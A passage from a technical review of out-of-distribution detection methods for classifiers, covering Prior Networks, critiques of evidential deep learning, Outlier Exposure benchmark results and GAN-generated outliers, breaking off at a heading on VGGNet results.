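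The same variability can also count as either kind of uncertainty depending on the model and its inputs, which is why Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention. For example, the classifier can't resolve the ambiguity of the euro coin's common side from a single photograph of it, but it could if it also saw the other side.

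### Prior Networks

Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, criticized the method of Lee and colleagues for failing to distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. Their alternative, the Prior Network, predicts a distribution over possible class distributions. It can therefore separate inputs whose classes are known to be equally likely from inputs whose class probabilities are unknown.

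They use the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive number αₖ, called a concentration, for each class. It gives a list of class probabilities μ₁ to μ_K a density proportional to

μ₁^(α₁−1) · μ₂^(α₂−1) · … · μ_K^(α_K−1)

The average probability of class k is αₖ/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of all the concentrations. The larger α₀ is, the more tightly the distribution clusters around that average. If every αₖ equals 1, all possible lists of class probabilities are equally likely.

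A Prior Network needs no extra outputs. It sets αₖ = exp(zₖ), so the average αₖ/α₀ is the ordinary softmax probability. The overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, indicates how familiar the input is.

With three classes, the intended behaviour looks like this:

| Input | Concentrations | Average probabilities | Entropy of the average | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and clear | 101, 1, 1 | 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.11 | 0.01 |
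| Familiar but ambiguous | 34.3, 34.3, 34.3 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.10 | 0.01 |
| Unfamiliar | 1, 1, 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.10 | 0.27 |

Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the class distributions that the Dirichlet covers. It is high when those distributions differ widely. Mutual information can therefore separate the ambiguous input from the unfamiliar one, which entropy alone can't do.

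The training loss for Prior Networks has the same structure as the confidence loss. The target is a Dirichlet concentrated on the correct class for a labelled example and the flat Dirichlet for an outlier, so training a Prior Network also requires outliers.

Malinin and Gales tested the idea on MNIST digits, using characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, as OOD inputs. With clean images, the entropy of an ordinary network's predictions gave an AUROC of 98.8%. They then made the digits hard to tell apart by adding heavy noise to the images during both training and testing. The AUROC fell to 58.4%. With a Prior Network scored by differential entropy, a measure of how spread out the Dirichlet is, the AUROC fell only from 100% to 99.8%.

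On CIFAR-10, where the classes are distinct, the second level added little, and most of the Prior Network's gain over an ordinary network was already present in its maximum probability. The ordinary network had AUROCs of 87.5% to 90.1% on three OOD datasets. The Prior Network's maximum probability gave 94.3% to 98.1%, and its differential entropy gave 94.6% to 98.5%.

On the noisy digits, the same Prior Network had an AUROC of 22.3% when scored by mutual information, far below chance. Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, traced this kind of failure to the direction of the KL divergence. They had originally minimized KL(target ‖ prediction), the same direction as in the uniform penalty. If an ambiguous input appears with three different labels, its combined target is a mixture of three Dirichlets, each concentrated on a different class. A single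 Dirichlet can cover all three only by spreading out, so the network treats an ambiguous input much like an unfamiliar one.

With the divergence reversed, the fully trained classifier instead predicts the average of the target concentrations. For targets of (101, 1, 1), (1, 101, 1) and (1, 1, 101), the average is (34.3, 34.3, 34.3), which is the ambiguous case in the table. Reversing the divergence also improved accuracy when the networks were trained without an additional cross-entropy term. On CIFAR-10, the original loss gave an error of 14.7%, the reversed loss 7.5%, and an ordinary network 8.0%.

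The same averaging shows what an ideal Prior Network predicts when it also trains on outliers. If ν is the extra concentration on the correct class (100 in the table), then

αₖ = 1 + ν · p(i | x) · p(k | x, i)

Summing over the classes gives α₀ = K + ν · p(i | x), which depends only on familiarity. With ν = 100 and ten classes, α₀ is 100 for the cat-or-dog photograph and 60 for the pickup truck, so the truck now correctly ranks as less familiar. The common side of a euro coin has an α₀ of K + 100, and a poker chip has K.

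### Objections to second-order predictions

Training data contain labels, but not the correct distribution over class distributions. Bengs and colleagues argue that no correct one exists, because the true class probabilities at each input are fixed. A distribution over class distributions can only describe the learner's state of knowledge, and a label gives no direct evidence about that.

For a loss to count as honest, they required the predicted uncertainty to shrink as data accumulate and to vanish in the limit. They proved that common losses fail these requirements when the term that pulls predictions towards the flat distribution has too little or too much weight. These losses are used in relatives of Prior Networks that train without outliers, such as evidential deep learning.

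In a simulation with a fair coin, Bengs and colleagues measured uncertainty on a scale from 0 (complete certainty about the odds) to 9.97 (no certainty). With a weight of 0.00001, the best prediction had an uncertainty of 0 after ten tosses. With a weight of 10, its uncertainty was still 4.87 after 100,000 tosses. At intermediate weights, uncertainty fell steadily as the tosses increased, but after 100,000 tosses it was still 1.58 for a weight of 0.1 and 3.22 for a weight of 1.

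Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, extended the criticism to Prior Networks with the reversed divergence. For a familiar input, the ideal α₀ is K + ν, where the designer chooses ν, so this ideal does not depend on the size of the training set. In their experiments, the predicted uncertainty hardly changed as the training set grew, even though accuracy improved.

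That is a serious problem for measuring how much a network has learned, but less so for OOD detection, which only needs α₀ to be lower for unfamiliar inputs. Shen and colleagues conclude that these methods are best understood as OOD detectors in which α₀ works much like an energy score. Even as a detector, a Prior Network trained with outliers showed no clear advantage over related methods trained without them, and its results were sensitive to the choice of network architecture.

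The best results in that comparison came mostly from training several networks and then teaching a single network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. Their predictions tend to be similar on familiar inputs and differ on unfamiliar ones, so the spread comes from actual differences between trained networks. The drawback is having to train all of them.

Later work has not settled the dispute. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, conclude that the resulting uncertainty is relative rather than absolute. It may indicate that one input is less familiar than another, but it does not measure how much the network has learned about either. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) adds that the spread of real networks' predictions rarely has the shape of a Dirichlet distribution. *Generalized Regularized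 Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) defends the approach, describing high uncertainty away from the training data as an intentional design choice.

Users of evidential deep learning still set the weight by hand. *probly* (2026), a software toolkit for uncertainty methods, uses a final weight of 1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on ImageNet. The absolute value of the reported uncertainty means little if it depends on a setting that varies a hundredfold between datasets.

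### Where the formula gives no answer

The formula for the ideal classifier describes the exact minimum of the expected loss. Reaching it would require unlimited data and a network that can represent any function. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that convergence can be infinitely slow and that real training methods have their own biases.

One of their experiments shows how large the gap can be. They trained a network to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from uniform noise, in which every pixel is random. Such noise could in principle produce any image, so p(i | x) is defined everywhere. The network separated CIFAR-10 from noise perfectly, but its average AUROC on seven other OOD datasets was 45.9%, slightly worse than guessing. Random pixels practically never form anything like a photograph, so the network learned nothing about unfamiliar photographs from the noise.

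If neither the training data nor the outliers has any density at x, Bayes' rule gives 0/0 and p(i | x) is undefined. Such an input contributes nothing to the loss, so every prediction for it is equally good. If both densities are tiny but not zero, only their ratio matters, so the ideal classifier can be very confident about an input unlike anything in its training. For example, with β = 1, an input that is a thousand times as likely under the training data as under the outliers has p(i | x) = 0.999, however small the two densities are.

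A real network's predictions on inputs far from both training sets depend on how it generalizes. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with SVHN house numbers as its only outliers. At the threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it accepted 0.03% of house numbers. But it accepted 92.0% of uniform-noise images, compared with 75.7% for a classifier trained without outliers. It also accepted 60.6% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 62.9% for the other classifier, so training on house numbers hardly helped it reject unfamiliar objects.

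## Outliers taken from existing datasets

The uniform penalty requires outliers, and the easiest source is a dataset already collected for another purpose. Detection performance depends heavily on the choice of dataset.

### House numbers and photographs

Lee and colleagues trained a 13-layer VGGNet, a convolutional network, to classify SVHN house numbers, with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers. They also trained one with the two datasets swapped. In both cases they tested the threshold detector on new images from the outlier dataset and on three kinds of input absent from training. The table gives the share of OOD inputs rejected at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images.

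| Classes learned | OOD test inputs | Cross-entropy alone | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 (used as outliers) | 47.4% | 99.9% |
| SVHN | Tiny ImageNet | 49.0% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| SVHN | Gaussian noise | 56.1% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (used as outliers) | 13.7% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 13.6% | 9.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0% | 10.5% |
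| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 2.8% | 3.3% |

The method worked almost perfectly for the house-number classifier, even on noise, which looks nothing like the CIFAR-10 outliers. House numbers resemble one another closely, so the network could probably learn a rough description of them and treat everything else as an outlier.

For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the penalty solved the detection of house numbers but made the detector slightly worse at rejecting Tiny ImageNet and LSUN images. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because house numbers do not cover the other test sets. The formula for the ideal classifier supports this explanation. A classifier that knows only CIFAR-10 and house numbers should treat a photograph of a bedroom as in-distribution, because the photograph is much more like a CIFAR-10 image than a house number.

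The same thing happened with AlexNet, an older and shallower network. Its rejection rate rose from 12.8% to 99.6% for house numbers, but fell from 10.7% to 8.1% for LSUN and from 6.7% to 1.0% for Gaussian noise. With ODIN instead of plain confidence, the rate for LSUN still fell, from 13.3% to 7.1%.

Lee and colleagues also plotted histograms of confidence for a smaller network trained on house numbers, with CIFAR-10 as outliers. With cross-entropy alone, the confidences on house numbers and on OOD images were poorly separated. With the confidence loss, the network gave low confidence to OOD images, including those from Tiny ImageNet, LSUN and synthetic noise, which were not used in training. When they trained the same network with other outlier sets, Tiny ImageNet and LSUN photographs improved detection more than synthetic images did.

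The researchers tuned β, the batch size and the learning rate on the kinds of OOD input they tested on, and they report the best test result for each method. This makes the gains look better than they would be in practice, but it can't explain the drops in performance on Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, since tuning would tend to hide them.

The other problem is that some of the AUROC figures are below chance. For the CIFAR-10 VGGNet, the AUROC on Tiny ImageNet was 39.6% with cross-entropy and 31.8% with the confidence loss. Yet the paper also reports that the cross-entropy network had a detection accuracy of 62.6%, the share of correct decisions at the best threshold when both kinds of image are equally common. The paper does not explain how this is consistent with an AUROC of 39.6%.

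Rounding could produce such a combination. Suppose that 80% of CIFAR-10 images and 55% of Tiny ImageNet images had confidences so close to 100% that they were rounded to the same value. The best threshold would then be right 62.5% of the time. Counting each tie as half would give an AUROC of about 63%, but giving ties no credit would lower it to about 41%, close to the reported figure. This is only a guess. The problem would not affect the rejection rates in the table, so they are the safer evidence.

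### Outlier Exposure

Lee and colleagues responded to the failure on CIFAR-10 by generating outliers close to the training data. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the same loss and looked for a better dataset instead. Their method, Outlier Exposure, uses a large and varied collection of real examples.

For classifiers of house numbers and CIFAR images, the researchers took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs scraped from the web, after removing every image that also appears in the CIFAR datasets. For classifiers of Tiny ImageNet and of Places365, a collection of scene photographs in 365 categories, they used ImageNet-22K, a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, after removing the images in ImageNet-1K. For text classifiers, they used sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

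A CIFAR classifier is first trained normally on labelled images for 100 epochs, starting from a learning rate of 0.1. All its weights are then fine-tuned for 10 epochs with the uniform penalty at a coefficient of 0.5, starting from a learning rate of 0.001. An epoch is one pass through the labelled images, so fine-tuning uses only a small part of the outlier collection.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose the penalty's weight using artificial OOD inputs. Some were uniform noise, and others were training images altered by averaging two together, cutting one into 16 squares and shuffling them, or inverting or shifting the colours. The researchers then tested one network on every test set with the same settings.

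The FPR95 figures below follow the paper's reversed convention, so they count normal images wrongly flagged.

| Classes learned | FPR95 before | FPR95 after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

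Each row averages eight or nine kinds of OOD input and ten training runs. House numbers had not helped the CIFAR-10 classifier, but it now improved on every test set. Training it with outliers from the start, instead of fine-tuning it, lowered the FPR95 further, from 9.5% to 6.2%.

In some cases the method achieved almost nothing, which the averages don't show. On CIFAR-10 images, the CIFAR-100 classifier's FPR95 fell only from 64.9% to 62.1%, and its AUROC rose only from 75.4% to 75.7%. On photographs of 69 scene types outside its 365 categories, the Places365 classifier's FPR95 rose from 87.3% to 87.5%. In both cases the unfamiliar images closely resembled the familiar ones. The largest gains came on inputs that differed more obviously, such as icons and emojis, where the Places365 classifier's FPR95 fell from 59.1% to 0.0%.

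### Text classifiers and language models

Hendrycks and colleagues ran the same kind of test on three small text classifiers. One sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics, one sorted questions into 50 types, and one classified film reviews as positive or negative. For text they reported FPR90, the share of normal texts flagged when the detector catches 90% of OOD texts.

| Task | FPR90 before | FPR90 after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
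|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup topics | 42.4% | 4.9% | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| Question types | 43.5% | 0.8% | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| Film reviews | 74.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 89.3% |

The film-review result is less clearly a success than it looks, because its OOD test sets include texts that the classifier could still label as positive or negative. One is a second collection of film reviews, from IMDB, and another is a collection of restaurant reviews. In image experiments, researchers would usually call such a change covariate shift. The AUROC for telling the two sets of film reviews apart rose from 54.3% to 85.9%, so the classifier had learned to be unsure about reviews it might well have judged correctly.

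The uniform penalty also works on language models, which predict the next word or character of a text. Hendrycks and colleagues trained small recurrent models on Penn Treebank, a standard text collection, then fine-tuned them on Wikipedia text to spread their predictions evenly over the vocabulary. Instead of the model's confidence, the detector used a passage's average surprisal, which is higher when the model gives the text a lower probability. FPR90 on emails, weblogs and other web text fell from 48.5% to 1.0% for the word model, but only from 99.0% to 89.4% for the character model.

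### What makes an outlier set useful

Training can work well with relatively few outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues often used about 1% of 80 Million Tiny Images, and cutting the outliers to 50,000 examples made almost no difference to detection. Wan and colleagues randomly discarded outliers when training a CIFAR-100 classifier and found that using more of them did not always give the best result.

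The variety of the outliers mattered more. Hendrycks and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with outliers from different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes and measured the results with AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve. It shows what fraction of flagged inputs are OOD as the detector catches more of the OOD inputs. Their tests had one OOD input for every five normal ones, so random guessing would score about 17%.

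| Outliers for the CIFAR-10 classifier | Average AUPR |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| 10 classes from CIFAR-100 | 78.5% |
| 30 classes from CIFAR-100 | 85.1% |
| 50 classes from CIFAR-100 | 85.3% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 90.5% |

When a CIFAR-10 classifier was trained with CIFAR-100 images as outliers, ten outlier classes gave more than half of the total gain, and using more than 30 added very little. When the datasets were swapped, the CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved. CIFAR-10's ten classes may be too few to represent the inputs that fall outside CIFAR-100's hundred classes, although the two experiments also differ in other ways.

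Outliers also have to be realistic. When outliers were made by adding noise to the training images, the classifier quickly learned to recognize the noise itself, and detection of other unfamiliar inputs did not improve. A similar problem occurred with text. Wikipedia sentences differ superficially from film reviews or questions, and a network can reduce the penalty by using those differences alone. Processing the Wikipedia text to look more like the training text improved detection significantly.

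Closer outliers may not be better for every kind of OOD input. Hendrycks and colleagues tried giving more weight to the outliers that were hardest for the network. This improved detection of the most difficult OOD inputs but slightly worsened detection of noise. Outliers can also help without resembling the test inputs. A house-number classifier trained with photographs as outliers became better at rejecting emojis, and replacing Wikipedia with books from Project Gutenberg changed the film-review classifier's AUROC only from 89.3% to 90.1%.

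These experiments explain much of the difference between the two studies. Images of house numbers are real and plentiful, but they are so alike that a CIFAR-10 classifier can keep the penalty low just by learning to recognize digits. No rule that simple works for a broad collection of photographs.

### A better score for the same network

Confidence depends only on the largest predicted probability, so Hendrycks and colleagues also scored inputs by the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution, the same quantity that training minimizes on outliers. A low value indicates an unfamiliar input.

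In the earlier example with β = 1, confidence wrongly ranked the pickup truck as more familiar than the cat-or-dog photograph. Cross-entropy ranks them correctly, at 3.84 for the photograph and 2.76 for the truck. The difference comes from the unlikely classes, which get 1% each for the photograph and 5% each for the truck. The logarithm of 1% is much further from zero than the logarithm of 5%.

On real networks, changing the score lowered FPR95 from 9.5% to 9.0% for CIFAR-10, from 38.5% to 33.3% for CIFAR-100, from 14.0% to 7.5% for Tiny ImageNet, and from 28.2% to 19.6% for Places365. The gains were larger for classifiers with more classes, where many classes are nearly impossible for any given picture. For the Tiny ImageNet classifier with Gaussian noise as input, the AUROC rose from 76.5% to 97.1%, which shows that the network had already learned to treat noise differently in a way that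 the maximum probability did not reflect.

### Separating the training outliers from the test images

The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it in 2020 after other researchers found racist and misogynistic labels and offensive pictures in it. The standard benchmark now takes its outliers from ImageNet, though Wan and colleagues still used a sample of 300,000 images from the withdrawn dataset as one of their outlier sources in 2026.

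The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark requires that the outliers used for training share no categories with the OOD images used for testing. In the first version of OpenOOD, the categories overlapped. Zhang and colleagues point out that a detector could then succeed by recognizing categories it had already seen, which made the test a trivial case of ordinary classification.

OpenOOD v1.5 takes its training outliers for CIFAR classifiers from TIN-597, an extension of Tiny ImageNet that shares no categories with CIFAR or the test sets. For an ImageNet-200 classifier, it uses the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues also removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet test images that overlapped with CIFAR, along with 1,305 scene photographs. Researchers choose their settings on separate validation images, which for CIFAR are 1,000 images from 20 Tiny ImageNet categories that the final test leaves out.

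The near-OOD test sets for ImageNet-200 are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 images that its creators checked by hand. The far-OOD test sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, which contains varied web photographs.

Wan and colleagues published results under this protocol in 2026, using ResNet-18, an 18-layer network. The table compares ordinary training with Outlier Exposure, both scored by confidence. Because the FPR95 convention is uncertain, these figures can be compared with one another but not with those from 2018.

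| Classes learned | Test group | FPR95, ordinary | FPR95, Outlier Exposure | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD | 48.17% | 19.84% | 88.03% | 94.82% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far-OOD | 31.72% | 13.13% | 90.73% | 96.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD | 54.80% | 30.73% | 80.27% | 88.30% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far-OOD | 58.70% | 54.82% | 77.76% | 81.41% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near-OOD | 54.82% | 52.55% | 83.34% | 84.51% |
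| ImageNet-200 | Far-OOD | 35.43% | 35.18% | 90.13% | 88.21% |

On CIFAR-10 the gains are large for both near-OOD and far-OOD inputs, but on CIFAR-100 they are large only for near-OOD inputs. On ImageNet-200 neither group improves much, and the far-OOD AUROC falls by almost two points while FPR95 stays nearly constant, which means that the detector became worse at other thresholds.

Methods that use no outliers can do as well on far-OOD inputs. T2FNorm, which normalizes the length of the network's feature vectors during training, had a higher far-OOD AUROC than Outlier Exposure on all three datasets in the same comparison, with 96.98% on CIFAR-10, 82.73% on CIFAR-100 and 93.38% on ImageNet-200. On near-OOD inputs, Outlier Exposure had the higher AUROC on all three datasets, by more than eight points on CIFAR-100 but less than two on ImageNet-200.

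Another 2026 comparison, *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues), is more favourable to Outlier Exposure on ImageNet. It tested classifiers of all 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes, with images from the larger ImageNet-21K as outliers. The FPR95, in the usual convention, was 75.2% with ordinary training and 61.9% with Outlier Exposure. However, the ordinary network classified only 68.7% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 75.9% for the one trained with Outlier Exposure, so some of the improvement may come from having a better classifier.

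Even so, a detector called Mahalanobis++, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes, reached an FPR95 of 49.5% on the weaker network without any outliers. Newer methods that do use outliers also go beyond the uniform penalty. Shen, Fang and colleagues learn one set of typical feature directions for the training images and another for the outliers, then compare how well each set reconstructs a new input. Their method reached an FPR95 of 36.3%.

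### Do the near-OOD gains come from a shared source?

The near-OOD gains on CIFAR are surprising because the CIFAR-100 classifier trained with outliers had a much lower FPR95 on near-OOD inputs than on far-OOD inputs, which are supposed to be easier. Wan and colleagues also report separate results for each test set, which show where the low near-OOD average comes from.

| OOD test set | CIFAR-10 classifier: FPR95 | CIFAR-10 classifier: AUROC | CIFAR-100 classifier: FPR95 | CIFAR-100 classifier: AUROC |
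|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other CIFAR dataset (near) | 36.71% | 90.54% | 61.26% | 76.70% |
| Tiny ImageNet (near) | 2.97% | 99.11% | 0.21% | 99.89% |
| MNIST (far) | 24.67% | 90.22% | 53.31% | 80.68% |
| SVHN (far) | 1.25% | 99.60% | 51.84% | 84.37% |
| Textures (far) | 12.07% | 97.58% | 55.83% | 82.18% |
| Places365 (far) | 14.53% | 96.58% | 58.30% | 78.39% |

The CIFAR-100 classifier's near-OOD average of 30.7% combines a nearly perfect result on Tiny ImageNet with the worst result in the column. Tiny ImageNet is also the only test set drawn from the same image collection as the training outliers, although its categories differ from theirs, as the benchmark requires.

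It is hard to say exactly how much of the gain this accounts for, because Wan and colleagues give only group averages for ordinary training. The ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier had an average near-OOD FPR95 of 54.8%. If it did equally well on both test sets, Outlier Exposure raised the FPR95 on CIFAR-10 images by about six points, and the entire gain came from Tiny ImageNet. Outlier Exposure helped with CIFAR-10 images only if the ordinary classifier's FPR95 was above 61.3% on them and therefore below 48.4% on Tiny ImageNet.

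The two test sets seem unlikely to differ that much in difficulty. VOS, which creates artificial outliers from the network's own features, had an FPR95 of 59.2% on CIFAR-10 images and 51.9% on Tiny ImageNet, so the two sets were fairly similar in difficulty without real outliers from ImageNet. The 2018 experiments, which used a different outlier set, also found almost no gain for a CIFAR-100 classifier on CIFAR-10 images.

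The CIFAR-10 classifier's improvement probably didn't come entirely from the shared source. If ordinary training gave it an FPR95 of 48.2% on both near-OOD sets, Outlier Exposure lowered that by 45 points on Tiny ImageNet and 11 points on CIFAR-100. Only about a quarter of the gain on Tiny ImageNet would then carry over to images from a different source.

Results for other networks follow the same pattern. With Outlier Exposure, the near-OOD FPR95 for CIFAR-100 was 30.7% for ResNet-18, 30.3% for a Wide ResNet and 32.0% for DenseNet. An FPR95 near zero on Tiny ImageNet and near 60% on CIFAR-10 would produce each of these averages. On far-OOD inputs, which share no source with the outliers, the FPR95 of the three networks ranged from 36.3% to 54.8%.

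A shared source could help for two reasons. The outliers might teach the network what the kinds of object in ImageNet look like, which would be useful. They might also teach it to recognize how the pictures were cropped, shrunk and compressed, which would be useless on images from other sources. The CIFAR images were processed differently, so the network could use these traces to distinguish them from Tiny ImageNet without considering their content. The benchmark's designers excluded the resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet because of similar traces.

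One way to remove this shortcut is to take the labelled images and the outliers from the same source. The 2018 CIFAR experiments took both from 80 Million Tiny Images, since the two CIFAR datasets are labelled subsets of it. The CIFAR-10 classifier's AUROC on CIFAR-100 images rose from 87.9% to 93.3%, and its FPR95 fell from 43.5% to 28.0%. Traces of image processing can't explain that gain. But Hendrycks and colleagues removed only the CIFAR images from the outliers, so other pictures of CIFAR-100's categories, such as pickup trucks, probably remained. The classifier may therefore have trained on the kinds of object it later had to reject.

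The ImageNet-200 experiment avoids both problems. The labelled images and the outliers come from ImageNet-1K, and the test categories are new. The near-OOD gain there shrinks to 2.3 points of FPR95 and 1.2 points of AUROC, as one would expect if the shared source produced most of the gain on CIFAR. However, ImageNet-200 also has larger images and more varied classes, which could make the task harder.

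Drawing labelled images and outliers from the same dataset can also change which method scores best. When Shen, Fang and colleagues trained on 100 ImageNet classes and took outliers from 800 others, Outlier Exposure reached an AUROC of 85.8% and their own method 80.8%. With all 1,000 classes and outliers from ImageNet-21K, their method was more than nine points ahead.

### A test on diseased apple leaves

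Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tried Outlier Exposure on a practical task where none of the test sets came from the same collection as the outliers. The task was to sort photographs of apple leaves into five classes: healthy, scab, rust, powdery mildew and frog-eye leaf spot. The classifier was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on 8,527 leaf photographs.

The outliers were 1,600 pictures from ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because ordinary ImageNet classifiers are confidently wrong about them. The test inputs were photographs of cars, textures and flowers. The flowers are the near-OOD case because a grower's camera could easily capture them.

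| Test set | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, Outlier Exposure | FPR95, ordinary | FPR95, Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 48.2% | 87.3% | 100.0% | 55.1% |
| Textures | 77.5% | 93.3% | 94.2% | 27.6% |
| Flowers | 41.5% | 82.6% | 100.0% | 84.7% |

AUROC improves greatly on all three sets, so outliers can help with inputs from unrelated sources. The detector would still be of little use against flowers, because at the threshold used for FPR95 it misclassifies 84.7% of either the flower images or the in-distribution images, depending on which kind counts as positive. FPR95 can stay poor despite a large gain in AUROC because it depends on the few images that the detector ranks worst.

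Part of the gain did not require outliers. Shah also replaced the softmax with five independent outputs, each estimating whether the leaf belongs to one class. All five can be low at once, so the classifier no longer has to divide 100% among the diseases. This change alone raised the AUROC on flowers from 41.5% to 79.4% and lowered the FPR95 to 74.5%, better than Outlier Exposure. On cars and textures, Outlier Exposure performed clearly better.

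The figures come from one researcher with limited computing power, who ran only small searches for good settings and reports no repeated runs. The baseline is also uncertain, because the results table gives an AUROC of 41.5% for ordinary training on flowers, while the discussion gives 58%. If the higher figure is correct, Outlier Exposure improved AUROC on flowers by 25 points instead of 41.

Training was less stable than the 2018 results suggest. With a high learning rate and a heavy penalty, the network collapsed towards uniform predictions even on the labelled leaves. Training with outliers from the start had been the better option in 2018, but Shah could not get it to converge reliably on about 10,000 images. Shah succeeded by starting from a trained classifier, lowering the learning rate, and training on the labelled leaves alone for a while before adding the penalty.

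## Outliers generated at the edge of the training data

When house numbers failed as outliers for the CIFAR-10 classifier, Lee and colleagues trained a second network to generate outliers, using only the labelled images. Nobody can sample every kind of unfamiliar input, so they aimed for inputs just outside the training data. They assumed that a classifier with low confidence on these inputs would also have low confidence on everything further away, but later experiments in two dimensions cast doubt on this.

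### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D takes an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image came from the training data. Their shared objective is

min_G max_D E_in[ln D(x)] + E_G[ln(1 − D(x))]

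where E_G is an average over generated images. The discriminator raises this quantity by giving real images outputs near 1 and generated images outputs near 0. The generator lowers it by producing images that the discriminator mistakes for real ones. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + p_G(x)), where p_in and p_G are the densities of real and generated images at x. If the generator reproduces the training data exactly, this equals 1/2 everywhere.

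A perfect GAN would be useless as a source of outliers. Every training image would be equally common among the outliers, so the formula for the ideal classifier would give p(i | x) = 1/(1 + β) for all of them. The penalty would lower the classifier's confidence on every image without changing their order. Real GANs are imperfect, and Lee and colleagues expected some GAN samples to fall outside the training data and be useful as outliers.

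### The joint confidence loss

To get more of those samples, they added the uniform penalty to the generator's objective and trained all three networks together. The joint confidence loss is

min_G max_D min_θ E_in[−ln P_θ(y | x)] + β · E_G[KL(U ‖ P_θ(· | x))] + E_in[ln D(x)] + E_G[ln(1 − D(x))]

The first term is the classifier's cross-entropy on labelled images. The last two are the ordinary GAN objective, which draws generated images towards the training data. Both the classifier and the generator minimize the second term, the uniform penalty on generated images. The classifier does this by changing its predictions, and the generator does it by producing images on which the classifier is already uncertain.

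Lee and colleagues justify the generator's use of the penalty by treating exp(KL(U ‖ P)) as a rough approximation of the training data's density, so inputs with more uniform predictions are treated as rarer. This requires a classifier that is already uncertain away from the training data. The approximation also fails for common but ambiguous inputs. Suppose a classifier identifies the country that issued a euro coin, and half the training photographs show the side common to all countries. Those photographs would get uniform predictions despite being common, so both terms of the generator's loss would push it to produce similar images.

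Leaving the training data lowers the generator's loss only if the penalty's weight, β, is large enough. Take a ten-class classifier that is 99% confident on its training images and uniform everywhere else. Its penalty is 3.82 on the training images and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the generator copies the training data and the discriminator outputs 1/2. Each generated image then adds ln(1/2) = −0.69 to the generator's loss through the discriminator and 3.82β through the penalty. An image outside the data adds 0 through each, so it gives a lower loss only if 3.82β > 0.69, which means β must be above 0.18. With a smaller β, the generator's loss is lower when it copies the training images, and the classifier is then penalized for being confident about images like those it was trained on.

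It is less clear what keeps the generated images close to the data. Lee and colleagues argue that the GAN loss is high for samples far from the boundary, but this depends on the discriminator being imperfect. A perfect discriminator outputs 0 for any image that never occurs in the training data, so a slightly deformed truck and pure noise have the same loss. A real discriminator's output changes gradually, so it may output 0.2 for the deformed truck and 0 for the noise, in which case the truck has the lower loss.

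### The training algorithm

Training repeats three updates, each on a batch of M examples:

1. **Discriminator.** Draw M random vectors z and M training images x, and adjust D to raise the average of ln D(x) + ln(1 − D(G(z))).
2. **Generator.** Draw M new vectors, and adjust G to lower the average of ln(1 − D(G(z))) + β · KL(U ‖ P_θ(· | G(z))).
3. **Classifier.** Draw M new vectors and M labelled images, and adjust θ to lower the average of −ln P_θ(y | x) + β · KL(U ‖ P_θ(· | G(z))).

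After training, only the classifier is needed, and the threshold detector works as before.

The algorithm is not guaranteed to converge. Lee and colleagues state that it is, because it "monotonically decreases the objective function", but the discriminator's update raises the objective. The generator and classifier then lower it again, and nothing ensures that these rises and falls shrink to zero.

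A two-number game shows how alternating updates can fail. One player chooses a to minimize the product ab, and the other chooses b to maximize it. The balance point is a = b = 0. With gradient steps of size 1 and b updated first, the pair (a, b) goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1), (1, −1) and back to (1, 0). It repeats this cycle forever and never reaches the balance point.

Even without the discriminator, the argument would have a gap, because each update uses a random batch, and a step that lowers the loss on that batch can raise the average loss over all the data. The joint loss may still stabilize in practice, but this has to be tested by experiment.

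### Results with VGGNet

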